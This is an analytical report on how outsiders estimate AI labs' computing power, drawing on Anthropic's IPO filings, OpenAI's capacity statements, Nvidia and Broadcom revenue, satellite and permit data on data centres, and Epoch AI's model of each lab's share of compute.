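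Press summaries of a filing can introduce errors. Asianet Newsable compares the third quarter's revenue of almost $17 billion with "about $11.5 billion a year earlier", but $11.5 billion was the previous quarter's revenue.

### Why $895 billion of commitments is not spending

The amendment of 2 November also gives the total of $895.4 billion for Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic raised the figure to $900.9 billion eight days later, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The total combines purchase commitments, which are promises to buy services such as cloud computing, with leases of equipment and data centres.

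| Date | Purchase commitments | Leases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | $55 billion | About $50 billion | About $105 billion |
| End of June 2026 | $265.6 billion | $321 billion | About $587 billion |
| Amendment of 2 November 2026 | About $314 billion | About $581 billion | $895.4 billion |

The first two lease figures cover only leases that had not yet begun. The last is the total minus the purchase commitments, so it may also include leases already in use.

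Anthropic records an expense only when a supplier makes capacity available, and most of the capacity it has contracted for doesn't exist yet. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that about $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The difference averages about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to December 2030. The remaining $448 billion averages $30 billion a year through 2045. Anthropic will presumably sign new contracts as the old ones end, so the lower average after 2030 doesn't mean that it plans to use less compute.

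Anthropic could also leave some of the contracts early. The largest of these, with SpaceX, has grown since SpaceX described it in May and is now worth up to $120.5 billion. Anthropic is due to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. But after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice at the end of March, it would pay at most about $22 billion for the seven months from December to June, and over 80% of the headline amount would go unspent.

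The terms of the other contracts vary widely. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. Nscale, a cloud company, can bill only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Lambda, another cloud company, has a contract worth about $41.3 billion, but either side can cancel $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on a facility in time. Anthropic also warned investors that some partners may fail to raise the money for the chips, in which case Anthropic would get less capacity and pay less.

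The $895.4 billion is too low in other respects. Anthropic expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on further TPU capacity and more than $20 billion on AMD chips, but Hindustan Times reports that the total excludes both because neither deal has a fixed price. The total also excludes any short-term capacity that Anthropic buys later. The $69.8 billion due in the next year is a far better guide to that year's compute expense than the total, but the actual expense could be higher or lower.

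Before Anthropic published its own total, journalists added up the contracts described in the October prospectus. Tom's Hardware got $782 billion to $807 billion, and *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* reported a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion. Both look close to Anthropic's total, but Tom's Hardware included the two deals that Anthropic leaves out. Without them, its sum is about $637 billion, 29% below Anthropic's. New contracts may explain some of the difference, as may deals that the prospectus mentioned but did not describe.

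### What Anthropic leaves out

The October prospectus left several numbers blank, including total commitments, the table of contractual obligations and third-quarter revenue. Companies often fill in such blanks by amendment, and Anthropic had supplied the total and the third-quarter revenue within a week. Other information is still missing:

- its capacity in gigawatts
- the share of its computing that runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD
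- its method for dividing capacity between training, research and customers
- a description of every large compute contract

Anthropic's contracts give a rough idea of its future mix of chips. The deals with stated amounts add up to about $643 billion on the latest figures, and TPUs from Google and Broadcom account for $282 billion (44%) of that. Anthropic may never spend some of this money, and the 44% share doesn't show which chips it uses now or how much computing power each dollar buys. The Amazon contract is particularly hard to interpret because it covers several types of chip.

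Anthropic must now publish new figures regularly because it listed its shares in November, raising $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It must file an audited annual report on Form 10-K and is expected to file quarterly reports as well, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*. It must also report certain major events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Most contracts signed in the ordinary course of business are exempt from that rule, so a new compute deal may not become public until the next regular report.

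The prospectus already covers the third quarter, so the next accounts should be the annual report for 2026, which will contain the first audited figures for that year. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) classes the company as a "non-accelerated filer", which gives it 90 days from the end of the year, until 31 March 2027, to file the report. None of these forms requires a company to disclose its power capacity or number of chips, so those figures could stay unpublished.

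### Testing the leaks against the accounts

Until Anthropic's prospectus appeared, estimates of its spending relied heavily on leaks. Press reports put its 2025 compute expense at $6.8 billion, which was 7% too low, and its revenue at $4.5 billion, which was 2% too low. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives the filed revenue as $4.59 billion.

Readers can also check several later leaks against the filings. Augment collected reports about the first half of 2026, and the blogger thezvi quoted Bloomberg's figures for the third quarter.

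| Figure for Anthropic | Leaked | Filed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute expense, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | −7% |
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.59 billion | −2% |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | $4.73 billion | +1% |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 (projection) | $10.9 billion | $11.56 billion | −6% |
| Operating profit, second quarter of 2026 (projection) | $559 million | $974 million | −43% |
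| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $16.96 billion | −1% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter of 2026 | 11% | About 15% | 4 percentage points too low |

The revenue leaks were accurate, even when they were projections. The profit projection was much less accurate because profit is a small difference between two large numbers. The leaked projection implied costs of $10.3 billion for the second quarter, and actual costs were $10.6 billion. Errors of 2% in costs and 6% in revenue made the profit figure wrong by 43%.

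Only one row is about compute, which is too few to establish how accurate such leaks usually are. If errors in leaked compute figures were centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20%, about 28% of the figures would still be within 7% of the truth. With a standard deviation of 50%, about one in nine would be. The result is good evidence that leaks about Anthropic were not wildly wrong, but weak evidence that they are usually within 10%.

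The cause of the 7% error isn't known. The leaked papers may predate the final accounts for the year or use a narrower definition than "compute and infrastructure". The test also covers only an annual total, so it doesn't show whether a leak divides that total correctly between training and other uses. It also doesn't show that OpenAI's investor papers are equally accurate, since a different company prepared them and different people leaked them.

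### OpenAI's statements and testimony

OpenAI has given its computing capacity as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. No auditor has checked these figures. Rounding alone could put the 2023 figure off by up to 25%, since 0.2 could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25. The meaning of all three figures also depends on whether they cover whole facilities, including cooling, or only the computing equipment. If the 1.9 gigawatts covers whole facilities, the computing equipment would draw only 1.1 to 1.7 gigawatts, using Epoch AI's range for the ratio between the two.

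Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud rent in 2025 fits the power figures reasonably well. OpenAI's capacity averaged about 1.25 gigawatts that year if it grew steadily. One gigawatt can run 690,000 H100s, which would cost $12.1 billion a year at $2 an hour each. At that rate, 1.25 gigawatts would cost $15.1 billion, 7% below Epoch AI's figure. The agreement is only moderately reassuring, because Epoch AI's estimate relies partly on OpenAI's disclosures, and OpenAI also uses newer chips with different prices.

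The best-known figure for 2026 comes from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who testified under oath that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute that year. His testimony is more credible than an anonymous leak, but the figure is a round forecast with no accounting definition. At $12.1 billion per gigawatt, $50 billion would pay for an average of about 4.1 gigawatts over the year. OpenAI started the year with 1.9 gigawatts, so if its capacity grew steadily, it would have to end the year with more than 6. OpenAI may have expected to expand that fast, or the $50 billion may include advance payments or equipment, which would not all count as compute expense for 2026.

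OpenAI filed a draft prospectus confidentially before it postponed its listing, according to Tom's Hardware. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews such drafts in private, and the company must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. If it abandons the listing before then, the public may never see the accounts.

Anthropic (2026) also announced a confidential draft, in a short notice on 1 June that contained no financial figures. The public version appeared 147 days after that notice and 15 days before the company set a price range for its shares. OpenAI's listing is now expected in 2027, so its audited figures for compute could remain private for many more months.

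### Models sold through cloud partners

Even if OpenAI published accounts, its compute expense and revenue for past years wouldn't be directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the two labs have accounted differently for sales of their models to businesses through large cloud companies.

When a business buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic reports the fee under sales and marketing costs, so its revenue must include the customer's full payment. Anthropic also pays for the chips on Amazon's cloud, whereas Microsoft paid that cost for OpenAI before 2026 and gave OpenAI a share of the sales.

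In a hypothetical example, a customer pays $100, the chips cost $15, and the cloud company either charges a $30 fee or gives the lab a $20 share.

| In the lab's accounts | Anthropic's method | OpenAI's method before 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $20 |
| Fee to the cloud company | $30 | None |
| Compute expense | $15 | None |
| Left for the lab | $55 | $20 |

The customer receives the same service in both cases, but only the first lab reports any compute for it. The first lab's revenue is also five times the second lab's.

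These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $7.8 billion. Fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, when all sales, marketing and partnership costs came to $120 million, so the fees were at most about $2.8 billion. If Anthropic had subtracted them from its revenue, the total could have been as low as about $13.5 billion instead of $16.3 billion, a 17% reduction. Its operating loss would have been the same because its costs would have fallen by the same amount.

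The effect on compute is smaller. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers in that half-year. If cloud partners' customers also accounted for 48% of this cost, OpenAI's old method would leave about $1.1 billion, or 13% of Anthropic's total compute expense, out of its accounts. That is within the 10–25% that Epoch AI allows for this accounting choice.

OpenAI's cloud rent in 2025 was an estimated $16.3 billion, 2.2 times Anthropic's compute expense. OpenAI's figure excludes the Microsoft chips that ran its models for Microsoft's customers. If including those chips added 10–25% to OpenAI's bill, the ratio would be between 2.4 and 2.8.

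## What do chip sales, data centres and electricity show?

Outsiders can measure a good deal of AI compute without figures from the labs. Chip makers report their revenue, satellites photograph data centres, and the companies that pay for the chips and data centres report their capital expenditure. Epoch AI has built public datasets from this evidence. These datasets give fairly good estimates of total computing power for the world and for the largest owners, but they rarely show which lab uses a particular chip.

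### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company but doesn't regularly publish how many it sells. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales therefore estimates the number from Nvidia's quarterly revenue. It subtracts revenue that didn't come from chips, splits the rest among the chip models, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

For the year from February 2024 to January 2025, for example, Nvidia reported $115.3 billion of revenue from data-centre products, including $102.3 billion for "compute" and the rest for networking equipment. A few percent of the compute revenue came from software and cloud services. Subtracting 3% for these leaves $99.2 billion. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China under US export rules, brought in about 13% of that. Nvidia put revenue from Blackwell, the generation that includes the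 GB200, at $11 billion. The remaining $75.3 billion came almost entirely from the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory.

| Chip | Revenue | Estimated price | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 1 | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
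| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 2.53 | 0.75 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | | 4.03 million | | 3.58 million |

The prices are the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges. Epoch AI's full model uses the whole ranges and works quarter by quarter, so its results will differ somewhat. The H20 made up about 25% of the chips but less than 5% of the computing power, so the number of chips can be a misleading measure of computing power.

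The weakest assumption is the price. Most AI chips have no list price, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, so the estimates rely on reported deals and remarks by executives. Some customers also buy complete servers from Nvidia, which raises its revenue per chip. The estimated price of an H100 in 2024 ranges from $25,000 to $32,000, so $75.3 billion would buy between 2.4 million and 3.0 million chips.

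Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave sales figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. He said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China up to October 2025. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. In H100-equivalents, the model's total is about 10.7 million, 8% below Huang's 11.6 million. The check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI adjusted its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's statement.

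### The world total and its owners

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total had tripled in a year. It leaves out some smaller chip families, which probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute. It also includes chips that owners have retired, but this matters little because two thirds of the computing power is less than a year old.

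Growth has been slightly slower since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In November it estimated that total capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year. If that rate held, the total would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth. For the five to have owned more than half, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle must together have owned at least about 15%.

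Who owns AI chips is a poor guide to who uses them. Epoch AI's dataset credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI hardly appears among the owners, although it used an estimated 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The dataset also assigns some jointly owned data centres to a single technology company, such as Meta's planned Hyperion site in Louisiana, which will have outside investors.

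### Chips sold and chips in use

Chip makers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, so they record sales before the chips are in use. Epoch AI applies a deployment lag of half a quarter to two quarters to Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's chips.

There is little direct evidence for that range. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 this had fallen to "within weeks", according to Epoch AI. Technical problems can make the lag much longer. In early 2025, racks of GB200 chips overheated, and many cloud companies reportedly had to wait months to use them.

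Because sales are growing so fast, even a short lag between the sale of chips and their use has a large effect on the share in use. If the stock of chips sold triples in a year, it grows by about 32% each quarter, so a lag of one quarter leaves 76% of the stock in use and a lag of two quarters leaves 58%. If the stock grew by only 20% a year, a lag of one quarter would leave 96% in use. On Epoch AI's figures, 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million would be in use with a lag of one quarter and 12 million with a lag of two.

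The same adjustment lowers the figure for Google's fleet from 4.98 million H100-equivalents owned to 3.42 million in use. The difference is about as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind.

Using a single lag for every chip introduces another error. Suppose the stock has grown from 10 million to 30 million chips in a year. If every chip takes a year to enter use, 10 million are in use. If a third of the chips enter use at once and the rest take a year, 16.7 million are in use, though the typical lag is still a year. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem but doesn't model it.

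### How satellite images become megawatts

Counting data centres avoids the deployment lag, since the aim is to find sites already in operation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres distinguishes them from warehouses by their large cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. Free low-resolution images show when builders clear the land, and images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better show how many fans each cooling unit has.

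Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment indicates how much computing equipment a building can hold. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that estimates cooling capacity from the number and size of fans. It then divides that capacity by an overhead factor to estimate the power available for computing equipment. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which the model converts to 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit for the site converts to almost the same figure.

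Permits can also help to estimate a data centre's power where satellite images can't. Backup diesel generators need an air-quality permit in the United States, and the application usually gives their number and power. Owners often buy enough generators to run the whole site, but the largest AI data centres increasingly have too few to do so. Tax agreements, builders' reports and grid operators' announcements of new demand provide further figures. For OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI found six sources that put the power of each building between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147.

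The last step is to convert power into chips. If the type of chip is unknown, Epoch AI infers it from the owner's purchases in the previous quarter. The answer can matter more than the size of the site. In Epoch AI's *Data Centers* from late November 2026, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most power, but two sites with less power have more computing capacity:

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents |
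|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 megawatts | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 946 megawatts | 1,112,000 |
| Abilene (Oracle) | 824 megawatts | 1,019,000 |

Electricity use would be an even rougher guide than power capacity, because data centres on average draw only 60–80% of the power they could.

The method can fail badly when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

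### New Carlisle, building by building

Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic. The site cools its chips with outside air and has none of the usual cooling equipment outdoors, so the fan method doesn't work there. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses air permits to estimate the site's power, and roofs and generators to judge when each building starts operating.

| Date | Buildings in use | IT power | H100-equivalents | Basis for the date |
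|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1–7 | 398 megawatts | 300,000 | Roofs complete for more than five months |
| December 2025 | 1–11 | 626 megawatts | 471,000 | Roofs complete for more than seven months; generators look finished |
| March 2026 | 1–16 | 910 megawatts | 686,000 | Time that earlier buildings took |
| October 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 megawatts | 818,000 | Rule of thumb based on the roofs |

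In the first row, each Trainium2 chip needs about 871 watts of IT power, including its share of the server and network. Dividing 398 megawatts by 871 watts gives 457,000 chips, or about 300,000 H100-equivalents at 0.66 each. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were already running in Indiana, so the estimate was roughly 9% too low.

The latest row is much less certain than the first. The most recent detailed image dates from 3 June 2026 and shows unfinished equipment around buildings 17 and 18. Epoch AI assumes both buildings were operating by October. They account for 127 megawatts, or 12% of the site's estimated power, and 16% of its estimated computing capacity. Their share of computing capacity is higher because Epoch AI seems to assume they have newer chips than buildings 1–16.

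Forecasts for the site depend on similar judgements. Weise and Metz, in *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*, reported a plan for around 30 buildings using 2.2 gigawatts, and a permit application from May 2026 points to 2.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects buildings 19 to 32 to open in March 2028, 22 months after it says foundations were visible. But it describes the same land as bare in its entry for the June 2026 image, so that starting date is doubtful.

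Epoch AI lists New Carlisle as the first site to reach a gigawatt, but the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Outsiders can't easily find out why. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and doesn't publish it, while Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the satellite images.

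### How large the errors have been

Companies have disclosed only a few numbers that can test Epoch AI's estimates.

| Quantity | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips sold outside China to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips sold outside China to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle, October 2025 | 457,000 | About 500,000 | −9% |
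| All Trainium2 chips, end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +79% |

The large error in the last row came from an estimate that Epoch AI published in January 2026, a month before Amazon gave its own figure. Epoch AI had counted chips at New Carlisle and a second site in Mississippi, then guessed what share of Amazon's total they represented. It now thinks the two sites held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. If that is right, they held almost three quarters of all Trainium2 chips in use, rather than the roughly 40% implied by the 2.5 million estimate. Epoch AI may therefore have counted the chips at the two sites almost correctly, even though its worldwide total was far off.

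The cooling model has been more accurate so far. Its estimates nearly matched the true cooling capacity in the two cases where Epoch AI knew it, and were between 77% and 118% of the reference value in others. Some of those reference values are estimates, and Epoch AI tuned the model on the same data, so its errors may be larger at new sites. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

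SpaceX's filings can be used to check the conversion between chips and power. Colossus 1 and 2 held about 200,000 Hopper and 250,000 Blackwell chips in spring 2026, according to the company's chip counts and Epoch AI's dates. Those chips would need about 0.8 gigawatts of IT power, while SpaceX reported 1.0 gigawatt. The two figures would agree if SpaceX's includes cooling.

Finding the sites is harder than measuring them. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered much less, with a dataset of more than 500 systems that made up only 10–20% of capacity. Many of the missing sites are probably below 100 megawatts and attract little press coverage. Adding up the known data centres gives a minimum for the world's AI compute, and scaling it up brings back the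 problem that spoiled the Trainium2 estimate.

### What capital expenditure buys

Capital expenditure is a useful measure because large companies publish it every quarter. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected global spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, or about $250 billion a quarter. The largest cloud companies had been increasing their capital expenditure by about 70% a year.

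Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives two other measures of spending. As of June 2026, the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. In the first quarter, investment in AI data centres and their equipment came to 1.4% of the US economy, or roughly $115 billion. This is much less than $250 billion because it covers only the United States and an earlier quarter, when spending was lower.

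A company's total includes much besides chips, such as warehouses for Amazon's online shop. Epoch AI estimates that a pure AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction, land and utility connections. Chips are only part of the server cost. A gigawatt can run about 480,000 GB200 chips, which would cost about $18 billion at $37,200 each, just under half of the $38 billion.

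The proportion can be much lower for companies that design their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025, or 13% of Alphabet's capital expenditure. Google also bought Nvidia chips, so its total chip spending was higher. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 chip costs Amazon about $4,000. A gigawatt of IT power could run 1.15 million of these chips, which would together cost about $4.6 billion.

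That casts doubt on Epoch AI's $39.3 billion cost estimate for New Carlisle. Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for every data centre, whatever chips it contains. If SemiAnalysis is right about the Trainium2, the true cost of the site could be more than $10 billion lower.

Capital expenditure can also leave out rented capacity and outside investors' share of a jointly owned data centre, so it is more useful for checking the growth of AI compute than for counting chips.

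### Rented sites and custom chips

None of these methods shows which team uses a chip or what for. Colossus 1 looked the same from above before and after SpaceX rented it to Anthropic. At Omaha, the cooling towers would look the same whether Google's chips were training Gemini or choosing advertisements. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative.

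For a rented site, even the company that uses the chips may be unknown. Cloud providers and labs often don't disclose which buildings their contracts cover, and a lab may rent only part of a site. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* names Anthropic as the possible user of the second Trainium site, in Mississippi. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 214,000 H100-equivalents, or 18% of its estimate of Anthropic's total compute at the end of 2025. Wrongly assigning one such site could noticeably distort the estimate of a lab's compute.

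The sales method is harder to apply to custom chips, since Google doesn't sell its TPUs to itself at a market price. Epoch AI instead uses the revenue of Broadcom, which helps design TPUs and arranges their production. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in its 2025 financial year. About 65% of that came from custom processors, and Google probably accounted for around 90% of the processor revenue, which gives the $12 billion for TPUs.

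The price then comes from an estimate of the production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000 at a 50% margin but about $14,300 at a 65% margin, and both are in Epoch AI's range. Published estimates for the TPUv7 range from $8,000 to $13,000. The split between TPU models is also uncertain because it relies heavily on conversations with industry experts.

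These errors matter more as Google buys more TPUs. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments and more than Google DeepMind's estimated total at the end of 2025.

Meta and Microsoft disclose even less about their own chips. In March 2026 Meta said it had "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips in use, most of them probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch AI leaves them out of its total.

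### Chinese chips and data centres

Estimates for Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, vary far more than those for Nvidia. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Huawei AI chips for 2025 and the research firm Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave only 200,000. The government figure may cover only chips made entirely with Chinese suppliers. Epoch AI largely follows SemiAnalysis and estimates 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The interval is narrow because Epoch AI sets aside the government figure, which would amount to only about 160,000 H100-equivalents even if all 200,000 chips were Huawei's faster model.

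Unlike Nvidia, the smaller Chinese company Cambricon reports how many chips it sells each year. Its annual report gives a total of 117,436 for 2025. Epoch AI subtracts an estimated 7,000 small chips for other devices, leaving about 110,000 AI chips, equal to roughly 29,000 H100s.

Smuggled chips are missing from the Chinese total in the ownership data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade records can't show what was in the servers.

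Chinese data centres often have fewer useful permits online, and their substations may be inside buildings. At Huawei's site near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, analysts looked for the coloured streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images, and for water vapour above the cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. It reduces the buildings' capacity to match a reported occupancy of about 76%, but that rate is for the whole Horinger development area, so Huawei's own buildings could be much fuller or emptier.

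## How do outsiders estimate a lab's share of its parent's chips?

Chip sales and satellite images show roughly how many chips Google and Meta own, but not how many their AI labs use. Outsiders estimate the labs' share by combining the chip counts with scattered evidence about how each company divides its computing among its businesses. The most detailed public attempt is a model that Epoch AI released in September 2026. It estimates the total compute that five labs had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

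| Lab | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Interval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 1.3 |

The table uses the current run of the model, which puts SpaceXAI at 635,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's announcement of the model put it at 615,000.

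The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38–51% of the 12 million to 16 million in use worldwide. The order of the top two labs, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is uncertain. If the errors in their estimates are independent, the intervals imply a roughly 40% chance that Google DeepMind had more compute.

### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

The estimate for OpenAI doesn't need an allocation share because the company stated its available capacity, 1.9 gigawatts. The model first estimates the power for computing equipment alone. It allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts either way, an error of −10% to +20% in OpenAI's own count, and a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts covers whole facilities, in which case the computing equipment would have drawn much less. The result is 1,950 megawatts for computing equipment, with an interval of 1,441 to 2,291.

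The second step converts power into chips. OpenAI hasn't published a list of the chips it rents, so Epoch AI assumes each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, shifted by the deployment lag. A longer lag means fewer of the more power-efficient GB200s had arrived by the end of 2025, which lowers the estimate. The central mix gives about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 1.74 million in total.

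A separate model starts from OpenAI's cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It estimates OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of each year and divides that rate by rental prices at the time. For the end of 2025, this gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, 6% less than the power model's estimate, though the interval is wider, at 1.14 million to 2.41 million.

The two models agree less well for the end of 2024. The spending model gives 506,000 H100-equivalents, while the power model gives 384,000, with an upper bound of 485,000. Rental prices may explain some of the difference. If OpenAI's spending grew at a steady percentage rate, it had reached about $10.2 billion a year by the end of 2024. That would pay for 506,000 H100-equivalents at $2.30 an hour, or 384,000 at $3.03. One-year H100 contracts cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024,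 so the lower estimate is plausible if OpenAI was still paying for much of its capacity under older contracts. The gap would also be smaller if most of the growth in spending came after the end of 2024.

Epoch AI prefers the power model because OpenAI stated its capacity for the dates in question, whereas the spending model estimates that capacity from annual totals.

### The calculation for Google DeepMind

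The estimate for Google DeepMind multiplies three numbers:

4.98 million H100-equivalents owned × 0.69 in operation × 0.46 used by DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

Outsiders estimate DeepMind's share of Google's chips from three numbers. The first is Google's total of 4.96 million H100-equivalents, made up of 3.73 million from its own TPUs and 1.23 million from Nvidia chips. The second is the 3.42 million H100-equivalents in operation after allowing for the deployment lag. The third is the share allocated to DeepMind, which Google has never published.

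Google has said about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. The model therefore estimates DeepMind's share of each half separately, counting Gemini for businesses in Cloud's half and research and consumer Gemini in the other.

| Part of Google's compute | Size | DeepMind's share of that part | Contribution to DeepMind's total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 50% (45–55%) | 35% (20–61%) | 17.5 percentage points |
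| Everything else | 50% (45–55%) | 57% (40–81%) | 28.5 percentage points |
| Total | 100% | | 46% (32–67%) |

Outsiders can estimate DeepMind's share of Cloud's half by comparing Google with its competitors. The investment firm Menlo Ventures ranks Google third in sales of AI to businesses, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI accepts this ranking but not the exact market shares. Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100-equivalents for all its inference at the end of 2025, so Google is unlikely to have needed more than that to run Gemini for businesses. Cloud's half contained about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so DeepMind's share of it was probably below about 58%, though the comparison is little help in estimating how far below.

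The evidence for the other half comes from Alphabet's spending. The line in its accounts that includes shared AI research came to $16.76 billion in 2025, nearly 90% of OpenAI's $19 billion of research and development expenses. OpenAI probably used about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of that year. DeepMind may have had more computing power for the same money because it mostly uses TPUs and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. According to SemiAnalysis, a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 with similar computing power. Epoch AI infers that each H100-equivalent costs DeepMind less than $1 an hour.

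If half of Alphabet's $16.76 billion went to computing, it would pay for about 960,000 H100-equivalents for a year at $1 an hour each. A lower price could push the number above 1 million, which Epoch AI thinks may be too high.

In 2023, Google's leaders saw ChatGPT as a threat to the survival of its search business, and the rapid growth of OpenAI and Anthropic gave Google a strong reason to supply DeepMind with plenty of chips. But Google also has other profitable uses for those chips. Its advertising revenue is about the same as Meta's, and recommendation systems use a large part of Meta's AI compute. Google also needs chips for search, maps, translation and self-driving cars.

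SemiAnalysis has published a direct estimate that roughly 40% of Google's entire computing capacity goes to DeepMind for training. This is hard to reconcile with Google's own statement, which leaves 50% of capacity for everything outside Cloud. Training is not part of Cloud, so it would take 40 of those 50 percentage points, and consumer Gemini, Search, YouTube, advertising and all other internal AI would have to share the remaining 10. In Epoch AI's model, DeepMind's research and consumer services together take only 28.5 points, and the top of the interval is about 40. SemiAnalysis may have measured capacity in a different unit from Google.

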